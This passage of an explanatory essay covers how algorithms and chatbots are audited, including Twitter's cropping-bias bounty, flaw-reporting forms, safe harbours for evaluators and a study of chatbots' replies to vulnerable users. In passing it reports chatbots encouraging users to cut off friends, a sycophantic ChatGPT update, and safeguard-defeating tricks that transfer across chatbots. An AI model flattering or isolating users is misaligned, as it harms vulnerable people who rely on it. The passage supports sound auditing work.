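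A member of Twitter's ethics team said it would have taken the company a year to find all these biases. Kayser-Bril points out that Twitter paid only $7,000 in total, less than the average reward for a single security bug. He also objects that Twitter had opened a relatively unimportant algorithm, which users could already test by posting pictures. Entrants were not given access to the software that matches users with advertisements, where a bias could deprive someone of a home.

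### Popularity is a poor filter

A user had already complained about the cropping tool in January 2019, when a preview of an article about AI researchers cut off the heads of both women and neither of the men. Few people joined the discussion and little happened, although the user who started it had about as many followers as the one who started the 2020 discussion. Shen and colleagues suggest that the Black Lives Matter movement may have made people more attentive to racial bias in 2020, but they leave the question open.

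Complaints with stronger evidence also do not reliably get more attention. Guests who gave a hotel the lowest marks on Booking.com found that the site still calculated a score of 2.5 out of 10. They had clear proof but got little publicity, partly because the site gave them no way to talk to one another. Business owners who accused the review site Yelp of hiding good reviews of businesses that did not buy advertising got far more attention and filed almost 700 lawsuits, but they never proved their claim. A company that responded only to viral complaints would have investigated the claim about Yelp first.

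Booking.com did eventually lower its minimum score to 1, so a quiet audit can still have an effect.

### Reporting flaws directly

Researchers who find a problem can report it to the company instead of posting it online. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 reporting systems. Three allowed anonymous reports and eight shared information with other organisations. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Some systems accepted only reports of security weaknesses, so a researcher who had found that a chatbot encouraged users to cut ties with their friends might not have known where to send the evidence.

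Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts and built a form that can send one report to several developers, security organisations and incident databases. Sharing reports matters because a trick that defeats one chatbot's safeguards often works on others. The form covers any "flaw", which they define as conditions or behaviour that allow a violation of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. Because the definition includes "implicit" policies and "other" effects, people can report harms that no company has listed. They can also report a flaw before it has hurt anyone.

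Reporters are asked to classify the problem early in the form, which helps the recipient but could disguise an unfamiliar harm. Dai and colleagues point out that such systems usually handle each report separately, so they are less suited to problems that become visible only when many reports are combined.

Reporting can also be legally risky, because terms of service may forbid the fake accounts and automated queries that an audit requires. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, support safe harbours for outside evaluators, meaning legal protection for research done in good faith. Brundage and colleagues agree, but would limit the protection to auditors who follow established practices, so that careless ones remain liable. That limit is reasonable if the practices are easy to follow, but requiring professional accreditation would exclude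 people like the Twitter users who swapped the politicians' ties.

A safe harbour would make it safer to study a system's outputs. It would not give anyone access to internal records or outcomes.

### An audit that added to its starting list

Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Chatbots Accommodate*, analysed real conversations to study how chatbots respond to vulnerable users. Many earlier audits had instead sent chatbots prepared messages about a crisis and scored the replies. The researchers began with categories from existing taxonomies, then read 1,000 messages over ten rounds, adding, merging and splitting categories. The final scheme had five categories for users' messages and seven for the chatbot's responses.

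In one part of the study, 110 people talked to a chatbot based on GPT-4.1 every week for four weeks. As the weeks passed, the chatbot asked distressed users fewer follow-up questions. An auditor who sent a single prepared message would have missed this, because each reply could look fine on its own.

Chu and colleagues did not establish that the change harmed anyone. Someone who gets fewer questions may feel less understood, or may be relieved. The study shows how an audit can go beyond the categories of behaviour it started with, but whether it found an unlisted harm depends on how the change affected users. The researchers also relied on users to donate conversations from the commercial apps Replika and Character.AI, and those users may have withheld the most troubling ones.

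### Timing, access and blind spots

An audit describes a system at one point in time. If an auditor had finished examining ChatGPT on April 23, 2025, the results would have been out of date the next day, when OpenAI began releasing an update that made it sycophantic. Brundage and colleagues warn that findings can become misleading within days or weeks. They recommend that auditors state the conditions under which a conclusion holds, and that major releases or serious incidents trigger a new review. They also recommend continuous automated monitoring, which is quick but detects only what someone has specified.

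Late findings can still be valuable. Obermeyer and colleagues published their results four years after their data ended, and the manufacturer could still change the algorithm. But changing it could not make up for the extra care that patients had already missed.

Companies can also refuse access or attach conditions to it. Brundage and colleagues report that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use private information. Auditors can sometimes get around a refusal by working with a customer instead, as Obermeyer and colleagues did with a hospital that used the algorithm. This works when the customer holds the relevant outcome records. A hospital has records of whether its patients became sicker, but a chatbot company has no comparable record of whether its users stopped seeing their friends. Even with full access to the company's files,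 an auditor would have to survey the users or the people around them.

Even auditors with good access choose which groups and outcomes to compare. Obermeyer and colleagues focused on Black and white patients, and their main comparison could not show whether, for instance, people who identified as both Black and Hispanic had particular problems. Publishing the data lets other people ask different questions, as Twitter's bounty did with the cropping tool, but medical records are harder to share. To protect patients' privacy, Obermeyer and colleagues released an artificial dataset that imitates the real one. Other researchers can use it to check the published analysis, but it may not reproduce patterns that nobody thought to preserve.
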